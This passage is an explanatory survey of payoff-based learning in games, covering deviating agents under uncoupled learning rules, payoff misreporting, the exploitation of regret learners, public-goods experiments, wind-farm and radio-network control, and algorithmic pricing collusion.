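The smaller game need not be interdependent, however, and then the others may not even do well for themselves. In this example, each cell lists the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3:

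| Actions of players 1 and 2 | Player 3 plays A | Player 3 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0 |
| A, B | 0, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.9, 0.1 |
| B, A | 0, 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0, 0.1 |
| B, B | 0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0 |

The social optimum is (A,B,B), with a welfare of 1.0, and no other profile has a welfare above 0.2. Player 1 gets 0 there and would get 0.1 by switching to B. When everyone follows the rule, players 2 and 3 can unsettle player 1 at (B,B,B) by both switching to A, which cuts player 1's payoff from 0.1 to 0.

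Now suppose player 3 always plays B, its action in the optimum. Player 1 then earns 0 from A and 0.1 from B, whatever player 2 does. It settles on B, and player 2 can't make it reconsider. Player 2 also settles on B and earns 0.1 instead of 0.9. As ε shrinks, the group spends nearly all its time at (B,B,B), where welfare is 0.2.

This result needs a very small ε, because payoffs of 0 and 0.1 are almost equally hard to accept. With ε = 0.01, player 1 would still play A in about 39% of rounds. Reducing that to 5% would require an ε of around $10^{-13}$.

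No other completely uncoupled rule would do better. If the payoffs at (A,B,B) are changed to 0, 0 and 0.1, player 1 plays B in all the best profiles with player 3 on B. A robust rule would have to lead player 1 to A in the original game and to B in the changed one. But while player 3 is stuck on B, player 1 gets 0 from A and 0.1 from B in both games, so it can't tell them apart. Marden and colleagues used the same argument for games that aren't interdependent. Both games here are interdependent, but one stuck agent is enough for the argument to apply.

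Shah and Marden's theorem also covers an agent that acts at random, but this case is less informative. If player 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma tosses a coin every round to choose an action, the players are away from (A,A) at least half the time on average, whatever player 1 does.

### An agent that is harder to please

A selfish deviant can follow the two-mood rule but raise its own $b_i$, the parameter that makes an agent harder to please and gives its payoff more weight in the sum the group maximises. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma use $b_i = 1/2$, they spend nearly all their time at (A,A). If player 1 switches to $b_1 = 1$, its payoff counts double. The weighted sum is then

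$$2(0.5) + 0.5 = 1.5 \ \text{at (A,A)}, \qquad 2(0.8) + 0 = 1.6 \ \text{at (B,A)},$$

and lower at the other two profiles. The players move to (B,A), where player 1 earns 0.8 and player 2 earns nothing.

The deviant doesn't need to know the game to try this, because in the limit of small ε, a higher weight never lowers its payoff. Let $R$ be the weighted sum of the others' payoffs. If $a$ maximises $R + U_j$ and $a'$ maximises $R + kU_j$ with $k > 1$, adding the two inequalities gives

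$$(k-1)\,\big(U_j(a') - U_j(a)\big) \ge 0.$$

Changing how often it experiments gains the deviant nothing, provided that $c_j$ stays at or above the number of agents.

Shah and Marden's version of the rule caps $b_i$ at 1, so player 1 can't gain in this way if player 2 already uses $b_2 = 1$. But the cap is only a convention, and a player who deviates could ignore it. With $c = 2$ and $b_1 = 2$, the tree calculation again selects (B,A).

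### A rule built for the deviant

Player 1 would not reach (B,A) by always defecting, because player 2 would learn to defect too. Player 1 would then earn 0.2 instead of the 0.5 it gets by following the rule. Shah and Marden construct a different rule that does lead to (B,A), even without exceeding the limit on $b_i$.

The deviant keeps a benchmark and a mood but never experiments while content. Even when nothing has changed, it becomes discontent with probability $\varepsilon^{\Phi(u)}$, where $u$ is its payoff, and starts choosing at random. When it has to reconsider, it accepts a payoff with probability $\varepsilon^{\Psi(u)}$. Since $\Phi$ rises with $u$ and $\Psi$ falls, the deviant soon abandons a poor payoff and holds on to a good one.

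Under the two-mood rule, all profiles are equally hard to leave. The deviant removes this balance. With Shah and Marden's choice of $\Phi$ and $\Psi$, the resistances in the Prisoner's Dilemma become:

| Profile | Player 1's payoff | Resistance of leaving | Resistance of settling there |
|---|---|---|---|
| (B,A) | 0.8 | 1.46 | 1.27 |
| (A,A) | 0.5 | 0.24 | 1.38 |
| (B,B) | 0.2 | 0.01 | 1.79 |
| (A,B) | 0 | 0.002 | 1.20 |

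Only (B,A) is harder to leave than to reach, so it is the only stochastically stable profile. Player 2 very rarely accepts a payoff of 0, but player 1 disrupts every other profile until player 2 accepts this one.

Shah and Marden prove that a deviant can secure its own maximum payoff this way in any interdependent game. To choose suitable functions, it has to know the number of agents, its highest possible payoff and the smallest difference between any two of its payoffs. The method also requires a small ε. In this example, even at ε = 0.01, the players would spend a large share of rounds searching, because 1.46 is only slightly larger than 1.27.

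### Why a better rule would not remove the incentive

Shah and Marden prove that no completely uncoupled rule can lead agents to the social optimum in every finite interdependent game without ever giving one of them a reason to abandon the rule.

Let $F$ be any completely uncoupled rule that leads agents to the optimum in all such games. Player 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma also runs $F$, but replaces each payoff it receives with a false one before feeding it to the rule:

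| Payoff received | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff fed to the rule | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.9 |

The rule receives no other information about player 1's payoffs, so both players behave exactly as they would if the false payoffs were real and both followed $F$ honestly. The game with the false payoffs is still interdependent, because payoffs that were different remain different. Its welfare is 0.52 at (A,A), 0.8 at (A,B), 0.9 at (B,A) and 0.21 at (B,B). By assumption, $F$ leads the players to the optimum of that game, which is (B,A). Player 1's true payoff there is 0.8, compared with 0.5 if it had been honest.

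The proof doesn't depend on how $F$ works, so it also applies to rules that nobody has invented yet. Player 1 doesn't need to understand $F$ either.

If both players distort their payoffs in this way, they both lose. Under the two-mood rule with a small ε, they would divide their time equally between (A,B) and (B,A) and earn 0.4 each on average. The choice between honesty and distortion then has these payoffs:

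| | Player 2 is honest | Player 2 distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 is honest | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.8 |
| Player 1 distorts | 0.8, 0 | 0.4, 0.4 |

The rule solves the original Prisoner's Dilemma, but agents face another one when they choose what inputs to give the rule.

Something similar happens with regret-minimising software. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who tell a learning program their payoffs and let it play for them. In one example, two firms have production costs of 1/2 per unit, and the market price is 1 minus their total output. If both report their true costs, each earns 1/36. If only one firm claims a cost of 3/8, it earns 1/32, because its program produces more and the rival's program responds by producing less. When both firms misreport in their own best interest, they claim costs of 2/5 and earn 1/50 each. In another example,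 however, both users end up better off misreporting than if they had both been honest.

### When deviation is a real danger

Incentives don't matter if one designer controls every agent. If one company owns all the turbines on a farm, nobody gains by reprogramming one of them at the expense of the rest. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, argue that only such cooperative systems justify assuming that all agents use the same rule. When agents have different designers, as they might if several companies owned turbines on the same farm, choosing a learning rule is itself a move in a game between the designers.

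Faults can still be a problem when the turbines have a single owner. A turbine that changes its setting erratically could keep its neighbours searching indefinitely, and one that is stuck could lead them to ignore its output. The owner may be able to detect such faults through a maintenance alarm, for example, and take the turbine out of the game. The turbines can't detect them, because a faulty neighbour may affect their power in the same way as one that is following the rule and still searching.

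The theorems are also worst-case results. They show that every rule fails in some game, but many games are harmless. If the social optimum already gives an agent its highest possible payoff, that agent can't gain by deviating. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe a simple rule for games in which both players always receive identical payoffs. The players act at random for a while, and each remembers its best payoff and the action it was playing when it first got that payoff. Then each repeats that action forever. Because their payoffs are identical, both remember actions from the same round, and these actions form the best profile they have tried, so neither has a reason to deviate.

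Even the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of the conflict between individual and common interests, gives an agent an incentive to deviate from the rule.

### Punishing what one can see

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, players who see each other's actions can deter defection. Suppose each cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever, and a payoff in the next round is worth $\beta$ times as much as one now. A defector earns 0.8 once and 0.2 in every later round. Defection doesn't pay if

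$$(1-\beta)\,0.8 + \beta\,0.2 \le 0.5,$$

that is, if $\beta$ is at least 1/2. The Folk Theorem generalises this to any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the others can hold it down to.

Punishment is harder if cooperation requires players to randomise, because an unusual run of actions may be due to cheating or chance. In *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026), players run a statistical test on each other's observed actions and switch permanently to punishment once the evidence is strong enough. One version of the test limits the chance of ever punishing an innocent player but deters only deviations that stay the same over time. The other deters any deviation but lacks that limit.

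These players know the game and have agreed on what counts as cooperation. Agents who are still learning the game have a further problem, even if they can see each other's actions. Shah and Marden's proof also works for uncoupled rules, under which agents see everyone's actions, because a player can run such a rule with a false payoff function. The player then acts exactly as an honest player with those payoffs would, so the others see no violation to punish.

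Brafman and Tennenholtz had already found this difficulty in 2004. They require the learning rules themselves to be in equilibrium, so that no player gains by abandoning its rule whatever the game turns out to be. They first ask for rules that quickly give both players at least their Nash equilibrium payoffs, and use two games to show that seeing actions is not always enough:

| Profile | Payoffs in game 1 | Payoffs in game 2 |
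|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | 6, 0 | 6, 9 |
| (A,B) | 0, 100 | 0, 1 |
| (B,A) | 5, −100 | 5, 11 |
| (B,B) | 1, 500 | 1, 10 |

The only equilibrium is (B,B) in game 1 and (A,A) in game 2. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so it relies on player 2's behaviour to tell which game they are playing. If player 2 behaves in game 2 as it would in game 1, the players end up at (B,B), where player 2 earns 10 instead of 9 and player 1 earns 1 instead of 6.

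If both players can see each other's payoffs as well as actions, the difficulty disappears. They try every pair of actions, work out the social optimum and play it from then on. If one deviates, the other switches to minimising the deviator's payoff. The optimum may give one player less than that player could guarantee itself, so Brafman and Tennenholtz also let players pay each other. For example, if the outcome with the highest total payoff in a Prisoner's Dilemma gives one player 0.9 and the other nothing, a payment of 0.45 would leave them equally well off.

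### Learning strategies for the repeated game

*Learning efficient equilibria in repeated games* (Jindani, 2022) combines learning with punishment. Its two players see each other's actions. Each knows their own payoff function but doesn't use the other player's, so the rule is uncoupled. The players learn whole strategies for the repeated game, in which an action can depend on what both players did in the last $m$ rounds.

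Each player has a model of the other's strategy and a response to it, usually close to a best reply. From time to time, it compares the model with the other's actions over a long sample of rounds and rejects the model if they don't match. If they do match, it still rejects the model with probability $\varepsilon^{f_i(v)}$, where $v$ is its average payoff in the sample and $f_i$ is an increasing function. A player that earns little therefore experiments more often. After rejecting a model, it draws a new model and response at random, with no possibility ruled out.

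Jindani proves that, with suitable settings, the players spend almost all their time close to a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game, in which carrying out a threat is also in the interest of the player who made it. Their average payoffs are close to the Pareto-efficient pair $(x_1, x_2)$ for which

$$f_1(x_1) = f_2(x_2),$$

provided that such a pair exists and gives each player more than it can be held down to. If the two sides differ, one player experiments much more often than the other and breaks up the arrangement. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, players with $f_i(v) = v$ would earn about 0.5 each, which is the social optimum.

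The strategies players learn must be forgiving, because players occasionally choose a wrong action by accident. If their strategy is to defect forever after any defection, one accident ends cooperation, and it takes two simultaneous accidents to restore it. Jindani shows that players with such strategies would defect nearly all the time, earn little and soon experiment with something else.

This protects a player against defection within the repeated game, but a player can still manipulate the outcome through its choice of $f_i$. If player 1 used $f_1(v) = v/2$ while player 2 kept $f_2(v) = v$, player 1 would experiment until it earned twice as much as player 2. The selected payoffs would be about 0.62 for player 1 and 0.31 for player 2. Player 2 still does better than the 0 it gets at (B,A) under the two-mood rule, because every equilibrium of the repeated game gives it at least 0.2.

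### Opponents who exploit regret learners

Agents who minimise regret don't rely on others to follow any rule. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their regret guarantee ensures that they earn at least about 0.2 on average, even if the other agent deviates from the rule. But an opponent who knows how they learn can still exploit them in other games.

The usual benchmark is the opponent's Stackelberg value, the most it could earn by publicly committing to one strategy and letting the learner best-reply. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) shows that an opponent can secure essentially this much against any learner with vanishing regret, and sometimes more by changing its behaviour over time. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, works through an example of the following kind, with the opponent's payoff first:

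| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Opponent plays Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

No fixed strategy earns the opponent more than 0. If the opponent usually plays Up, the learner replies with Left, and if the opponent usually plays Down, the learner replies with Middle. If the opponent mixes Up and Down more evenly, the learner plays Right, but the opponent is still playing Up too often to profit.

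Suppose the learner always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far, which many regret-minimising rules do approximately. The opponent plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. After the first 500 rounds, the learner's totals for Left, Middle and Right are 50, −500 and 0. After 50 rounds of Down, Left's total has fallen to 0 and the learner switches to Right. Middle is the best reply to Down, but its total is still −450 and takes the remaining 450 rounds to reach 0. The opponent earns 2 in each of those rounds, which averages 0.9 per round over the whole game.

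The learner ends with a total of 0, and no single action would have earned more, so it has no external regret. But its internal regret is large, because Middle would have earned 1 in each of the 450 rounds in which it played Right. The opponent can't do this if the learner's internal regret vanishes. In the rounds where the learner plays a given action, that action must then be nearly a best reply to the opponent's average behaviour in those rounds, so the opponent earns little more than it would by committing to that behaviour from the start.

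*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) compares learning rules by how well they do against opponents with every possible payoff function. It shows that, in some games, popular regret-minimising rules such as multiplicative weights are dominated, meaning another rule does at least as well against every opponent and clearly better against some. Rules with vanishing swap regret are never dominated. In some games, though, both sides gain when the learner uses an exploitable rule.

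This protection weakens with several learners or limited budgets. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, show that an opponent can manipulate a group of learners even if each of them has vanishing swap regret. They construct rules that prevent this if all the learners use them, but the rules require computing a Nash equilibrium every round. They also prove that no fast method works for every game unless Nash equilibria can be computed quickly, which computer scientists doubt. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) points out that a learner with a fixed budget for the whole game, as bidders in advertising auctions often have, can't guarantee low regret of either kind.

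## Tests in laboratories, wind farms, radio networks and markets

People who see only their own payoffs don't follow the two-mood rule. In laboratory games where cooperation would benefit everyone, they gradually stop cooperating. Engineers can program wind turbines and radios to follow a rule, but the rule may not work fast enough. Sellers using pricing software that ignores competitors' prices have ended up charging almost as much as a monopolist.

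### People inside a black box

Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in a black box*, put 236 people in nearly the position of a completely uncoupled agent. In each round, a subject received 40 coins and could put any number of them into a "black box". The instructions described the box as a mathematical function with a random component, which might return more or fewer coins than the subject put in. The subjects were actually playing a public goods game in groups of four, and the apparent randomness came from the behaviour of the other three members.

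The experimenters multiplied the group's coins by a rate of return $e$ and divided the result equally, so a subject who put in $c_i$ coins earned

$$40 - c_i + \frac{e}{4}\sum_j c_j.$$

With $e = 1.6$, each coin returns 0.4 to its contributor, so contributing nothing is best whatever the others do. If everyone contributes nothing, each player earns 40, but each would earn 64 if they all contributed everything. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma again, with more players and more actions. With $e = 6.4$, each coin returns 1.6 to its contributor, so contributing everything is best for both the individual and the group. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and the experimenters formed new groups at random in every round.

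Subjects searched differently depending on how their payoff had just changed:

| Behaviour in the next round | After a fall in payoff | After a rise or no change |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the same contribution | 23% | 33% |
| Average size of a change, in coins | 11.4 | 9.2 |
| Standard deviation of the changes | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| Returned to the old contribution after trying a new one | 21% | 8% |

All four differences are statistically significant and in the direction that trial and error learning predicts. Subjects also reacted to changes that others had caused. When subjects had kept the same contribution for two rounds, they were about 13% more likely to search after their payoff fell than after it rose. Young draws the same distinction between falls and rises with his watchful and hopeful moods.

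But the subjects changed their actions far more often than Young's agents, which almost always repeat an action when content. *Learning in a Black Box* (2013), a working paper by Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues, reports that subjects changed their contribution in 72% of rounds. It also reports that they didn't explore evenly, since 62% of their contributions were multiples of five.

The paper also reports a "directional bias", meaning that people tend to continue in a direction that has paid off. The averages show a weaker effect, in which success mostly made people reverse less. When subjects raised their contribution and then changed it again, they lowered it by 1.6 coins on average if their payoff had not fallen after the increase, and by 6.5 coins if it had.

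When $e$ was 1.6, contributions began close to random and drifted towards zero. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2022) summarises the original results as a fall from 40–50% of the budget to about 15% in the final round. The decline was much the same when subjects knew the rules and saw their groupmates' decisions. When $e$ was 6.4, some subjects learned to contribute everything and others never did.

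Their own payoffs were therefore enough to move people towards the Nash equilibrium, and in the low-return game this took them away from the social optimum. But the design gave cooperation little chance, because the groups changed every round and most of the people a free-rider had hurt were in other groups by the next round. Under the two-mood rule, cooperation lasts only because the injured players' reactions affect the player who defected.

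### What more information changes

Subjects in the same experiment also played with more information. In one treatment they knew the rules and saw their groupmates' contributions, and in another they also saw everyone's payoffs. Most of the search patterns persisted, although subjects changed their contributions less often. The exception was part of the directional bias: after subjects had lowered their contribution, whether this had raised their payoff no longer had a significant effect on what they did next.

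In the game with the low return, subjects contributed less when they could also see one another's payoffs. In the game with the high return, more information did not reliably lead them to their best action. Nax and colleagues conclude that some people still act as if they were in a black box when they aren't. That is possible, but subjects who can see what the others do may also change their contributions after a bad round because the others disappointed them.

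Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, designed an experiment to separate these two explanations. They explained the rules of the game to 616 people in Switzerland, who then played nine rounds in fixed groups of four. Each had 20 units to spend per round, and the return was again 1.6. After each round, depending on their group, players saw only their own payoffs, only their groupmates' contributions (individually or as an average), both, or neither.

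Contributions fell from 49% to 18% among people who saw only their payoffs, and from 47% to 29% among people who saw only the others' contributions. In the last round, those who saw only their payoffs earned about 22.2 units on average and those who saw only the others' contributions earned about 23.5, whereas full cooperation would have paid 32.

The most informative comparison is between people who saw only contributions and people who also saw their payoffs. Contributions fell 1.5 percentage points per round faster in the second group. Someone who understands the rules can calculate their payoff from the contributions, so showing it should make no difference. Many subjects had evidently not worked out what contributing cost them. Before the main game, 82% of subjects had contributed to a group of computers, where the money helped nobody.

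Burton-Chellew and Guérin estimate that seeing others' contributions sped up the decline by 0.9 points per round compared with seeing nothing. The difference is not statistically significant, but only 21 groups saw nothing, and the confidence interval extends to 2.2 points, which is more than the 1.7-point difference between seeing only payoffs and seeing only contributions. Their description of the effect as negligible is therefore too strong.

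People who see others' payoffs may also respond less to others' actions. *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games* (2015) compares how well several behavioural rules explain play under different amounts of information. In a review of this line of work, Burton-Chellew and West report that subjects responded to their groupmates' decisions only when they could not also see those groupmates' payoffs. They suggest that apparent reciprocity may partly be an attempt to learn from others.

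### When other people's behaviour drowns out one's own

How fast people learn in a black box depends on how clearly their payoff reflects their own action. Burton-Chellew and West tested this by replacing a subject's groupmates with computers that contributed a random number of coins from 0 to 20. Each coin returned a fixed amount to every member of the group. The first two numerical columns below show the cost of contributing all 20 coins and the standard deviation that the computers' choices add to the subject's payoff.

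| Group | Cost of contributing 20 coins | Variation caused by others | Average contribution, round 16 | Average contribution, round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 members, 0.4 per coin | 12 | 3.4 | 4.7 | – |
| 3 members, 0.8 per coin | 4 | 6.9 | 9.4 | 6.2 |
| 12 members, 0.4 per coin | 12 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 5.4 |

In the first case the cost is easy to see, and most people find it within 16 rounds. In the other two, contributions after 16 rounds were still about what random choice would produce, and learning showed only after 40 rounds. Groups of real people gave similar results in the 16-round games, so the learning doesn't depend on the other players learning too.

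Noise causes a similar problem for the two-mood rule. In these games, though, the difficulty of learning helped the group. Each coin contributed was worth more to the group than it cost, and people kept contributing because they hadn't yet learned that doing so was unprofitable for them.

### Wind farms

A turbine takes energy out of the wind, so the air behind it moves more slowly. The power available to the next turbine is proportional to the cube of the wind speed, so even a modest slowdown reduces it sharply. In the usual idealised model, a turbine that slows the air by a fraction $a$ at its rotor leaves a wake slower by $2a$, and its own power is proportional to $4a(1-a)^2$. A turbine by itself produces the most power at $a = 1/3$.

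Suppose that a second turbine stands directly in the wake and makes the most of the wind that reaches it. Together the two produce

$$4a(1-a)^2 + \tfrac{16}{27}(1-2a)^3,$$

which is highest at $a = 1/5$. If the front turbine moves from 1/3 to 1/5, it loses about 14% of its power, the rear turbine produces nearly six times as much as before, and the total rises by 4%. The model exaggerates the rear turbine's losses, because a real wake mixes with the faster air around it. But it shows why a farm whose turbines each maximise their own power wastes some of the wind. Bitar and Seiler (2013), in *Coordinated Control of a Wind Turbine Array*, cite more detailed simulations with the same result.

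Real farms have many turbines, and their wakes overlap differently as the wind changes direction. Dong (2022), in *Data driven wind farm control via multi player deep reinforcement learning*, writes that control based on a model of the farm can work well, but that such models are complex and inevitably inaccurate. Marden, Ruben and Pao (2013), in *A Model-Free Approach to Wind Farm Control Using Game Theoretic Methods*, were early advocates of control without a model. In their approach, turbines randomly change their settings and keep the changes that raise the farm's total power.

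Each turbine then needs the farm's total power as well as its own. The learning is still completely uncoupled formally, because the total becomes each turbine's payoff, but someone has to measure that total and send it to every turbine. The front turbine can then learn that slowing down raises the farm's total power, even if its own output doesn't show the gain. Deljouyi (2020), in *Wind farm power output optimization using cooperative control methods*, likewise treats the farm as a game in which all turbines have identical interests.

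Wind turbines can produce more power even without a common goal. Ciri, Rotea and Leonardi (2017) simulated the turbulent flow through an array of turbines and tested two versions of extremum-seeking control, which varies a setting slightly and moves it in the direction that increases power. In one version each turbine maximised its own power, and in the other the controllers jointly maximised total power. Both produced more power than the standard settings. Maximising each turbine's own power probably helps because a turbine in a wake is working in conditions it wasn't designed for. According to *Control strategies for wind farm power optimization*, such a turbine can reduce its losses by adjusting its blades or generator, while turbines in front can weaken their wakes or steer them aside.

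The main doubt about payoff-based rules is speed. Bitar and Seiler warn that these rules may perform worse if the wind changes faster than the turbines learn. Suppose the turbines stand 800 metres apart in a wind of 8 metres per second. A change at one turbine takes at least 100 seconds to reach the next, so a round can't usefully be shorter than that. Two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma who follow the two-mood rule with ε = 0.01 need on the order of a hundred rounds to settle for the first time, or about three hours at 100 seconds per round. If they settled on a poor profile, they would stay there for about 5,000 rounds, or nearly six days. By then the wind would have changed many times, and the payoffs would have changed with it.

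### Radio networks

Radios can play many rounds in the time a turbine needs for one. *Distributed Power Allocation with SINR Constraints Using Trial and Error Learning* (Rose, Perlaza and colleagues, 2012) simulates pairs of transmitters and receivers that share a few channels. Each transmitter picks a channel and a power level. Its message gets through if its signal is strong enough compared with the noise and interference from other transmitters on the same channel. The goal is to connect as many pairs as possible with as little total power as possible.

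A transmitter using power $p$ out of a maximum $P$ receives the payoff

$$\frac{1}{1+\beta}\Big(\frac{P-p}{P} + \beta s\Big),$$

where $s$ is 1 if its message got through and 0 otherwise. The receiver only has to send back this one bit. The designer sets $\beta$ higher than the number of pairs, $K$. One more successful connection then adds $\beta/(1+\beta)$ to welfare, and no saving in power can outweigh it, since all the transmitters together can save at most $K/(1+\beta)$.

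The transmitters follow Pradelski and Young's rule, so as ε approaches zero they favour the pure equilibrium with the highest welfare. This equilibrium is also the best configuration for the network if there are at least as many channels as pairs and every pair could connect on any channel that no other pair was using.

In the main simulation, four pairs shared five channels and had eight power levels, which gives 2.56 million action profiles. With ε = 0.02, all four pairs were connected after about 600 rounds on average, and they reached the best equilibrium after about 2,200. Rose and colleagues concede that 2,200 rounds may be too many for some uses, but the network's configurations along the way are only slightly inefficient.

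Reaching the best equilibrium is easier than staying there. Rose and colleagues also derive an approximate formula for the share of rounds the network spends at an equilibrium, which guarantees only about 25% with the settings above. The share of rounds in which everyone is connected should be much higher, because a pair can use more power than necessary and still connect. If six of the eight power levels were enough on a free channel, the corresponding formula would give roughly 80%.

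By the same formulas, guaranteeing that the network spends 90% of rounds at equilibrium would require lowering ε to about 0.0003. The network would then take about 140 times as long to reach equilibrium, or some 300,000 rounds. The simulations also hold every channel's quality constant, which becomes less plausible the longer the search lasts.

*PPA-Game* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies a rule of this family to a model of online media. Creators choose topics for their videos, and each topic's audience divides among its creators in proportion to their quality. Of 20 million randomly generated games, only one had no pure equilibrium. The paper's learning rule, which draws on work by Bistritz and Leshem and by Pradelski and Young, keeps each creator's regret at slightly more than the order of $\log T$. The tests used simulated creators, so they provide little evidence about how real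 creators choose topics.

### Sellers who ignore their rivals' prices

Online shops often set prices with software that tries different prices and tracks the profits. Much of this software treats the seller as a monopolist and any effect of competitors as chance. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, studied what happens when two competing sellers both use it.

In their simulations, a seller that charges $p$ while its rival charges $p'$ sells $0.48 - 0.9p + 0.6p'$ units at no cost. The Nash equilibrium price is 0.4, and a monopolist who owned both products would charge 0.8. Each seller chooses from 91 prices and observes only its own profit, with some random noise. It uses an upper confidence bound rule, which always plays the action with the highest value of

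$$\text{average profit so far} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}},$$

where $t$ is the round and $n$ is the number of times the seller has tried that action. (The main simulations use a refined version.) The second term makes the seller return now and then to prices it has rarely tried.

After two million rounds, the median price was 0.47 when profits were noisiest, not far above the equilibrium, and 0.75 when they were least noisy, close to the monopoly price. The two sellers had no way to communicate or punish each other, and neither could see the other's price.

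The running Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this happens. Let A be a high price and B a low one, and suppose there is no noise. Both sellers happen to try A in the first round, earning 0.5 each, and B in the second, earning 0.2 each. Their records are now identical, and the rule involves no randomness once both have tried each price, so they make the same choice in every later round. Both prefer A. From time to time the second term makes B worth another try for both sellers at once, so each earns 0.2 again and returns to A. Neither ever learns that B would earn 0.8 against a rival playing A. In a million rounds they play B only about 300 times.

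The sellers also end up making the same choices if they start out mismatched. Each then has a record of 0 for A and 0.8 for B, which misleads both in the same way. From the third round on they choose alike, and their averages approach 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B. Hansen and colleagues prove that without noise, two sellers choosing between two prices in a game of this kind always end up charging the high price in nearly every round.

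Noise prevents this by making the two records differ. The sellers then try the low price at different times, and each learns that undercutting is profitable. In the simulations, the two sellers' median prices were within one cent of each other in 3% of the runs with the most noise and 69% of those with the least.

Correlation also distorts what a seller learns about its customers. If its rival's price always moves with its own, it sees demand fall by 0.3 for each unit of price instead of 0.9. It therefore thinks that buyers care less about its price than they do. (The paper calls this overestimating price sensitivity, which is true only if one counts the minus sign.)

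Two further simulations support this explanation. When both sellers explored by picking a random price in 1% of rounds, their experiments were independent and the median price stayed at 0.41 or 0.42 whatever the noise. When one seller copied the other's price, the median lay between 0.65 and 0.80. These results also fit Chu and colleagues' theorem, in which firms overlook their rivals, vary their output randomly and independently, and converge to the Nash equilibrium.

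So two sellers can reach their joint optimum without moods or benchmarks, but the result is fragile because the proof requires them to have identical payoffs, use the same rule and set prices simultaneously. Hansen and colleagues leave open how much noise would break the pattern and what happens if sellers take turns. With the least noise, each seller earned only 81% of what it could have earned against its rival's prices, so a seller that experimented independently would have reason to deviate.

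The sellers' optimum is also bad for their customers, whose interests don't count towards welfare in this game. Whether a rule that maximises the agents' total payoff is desirable therefore depends on who counts as an agent. When both prices rise from 0.4 to 0.8, each seller's profit rises from 0.144 to 0.192 and its sales fall by a third. By the usual measure of consumer surplus, buyers lose 0.24 per round, two and a half times the sellers' combined gain.

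Hansen and colleagues looked for signs of this pattern in Amazon prices, comparing the two most prominent sellers of each of 830 products. The correlation between the two sellers' prices tended to be close to either 0 or 1. Where demand was steadiest, judging by the flow of new reviews, the two sellers' prices were more correlated and were higher relative to other sellers' prices. The theory predicts this, but the data don't include the sellers' algorithms or costs, and a shared cost could also make their prices move together.

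Earlier research on pricing algorithms mostly studied sellers who see each other's prices and can learn to punish a rival for undercutting them. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, concludes that preventing such threats would not keep prices competitive when sellers are optimising their own revenue. Regulators who concentrated only on algorithms that make threats could therefore miss other causes of high prices.
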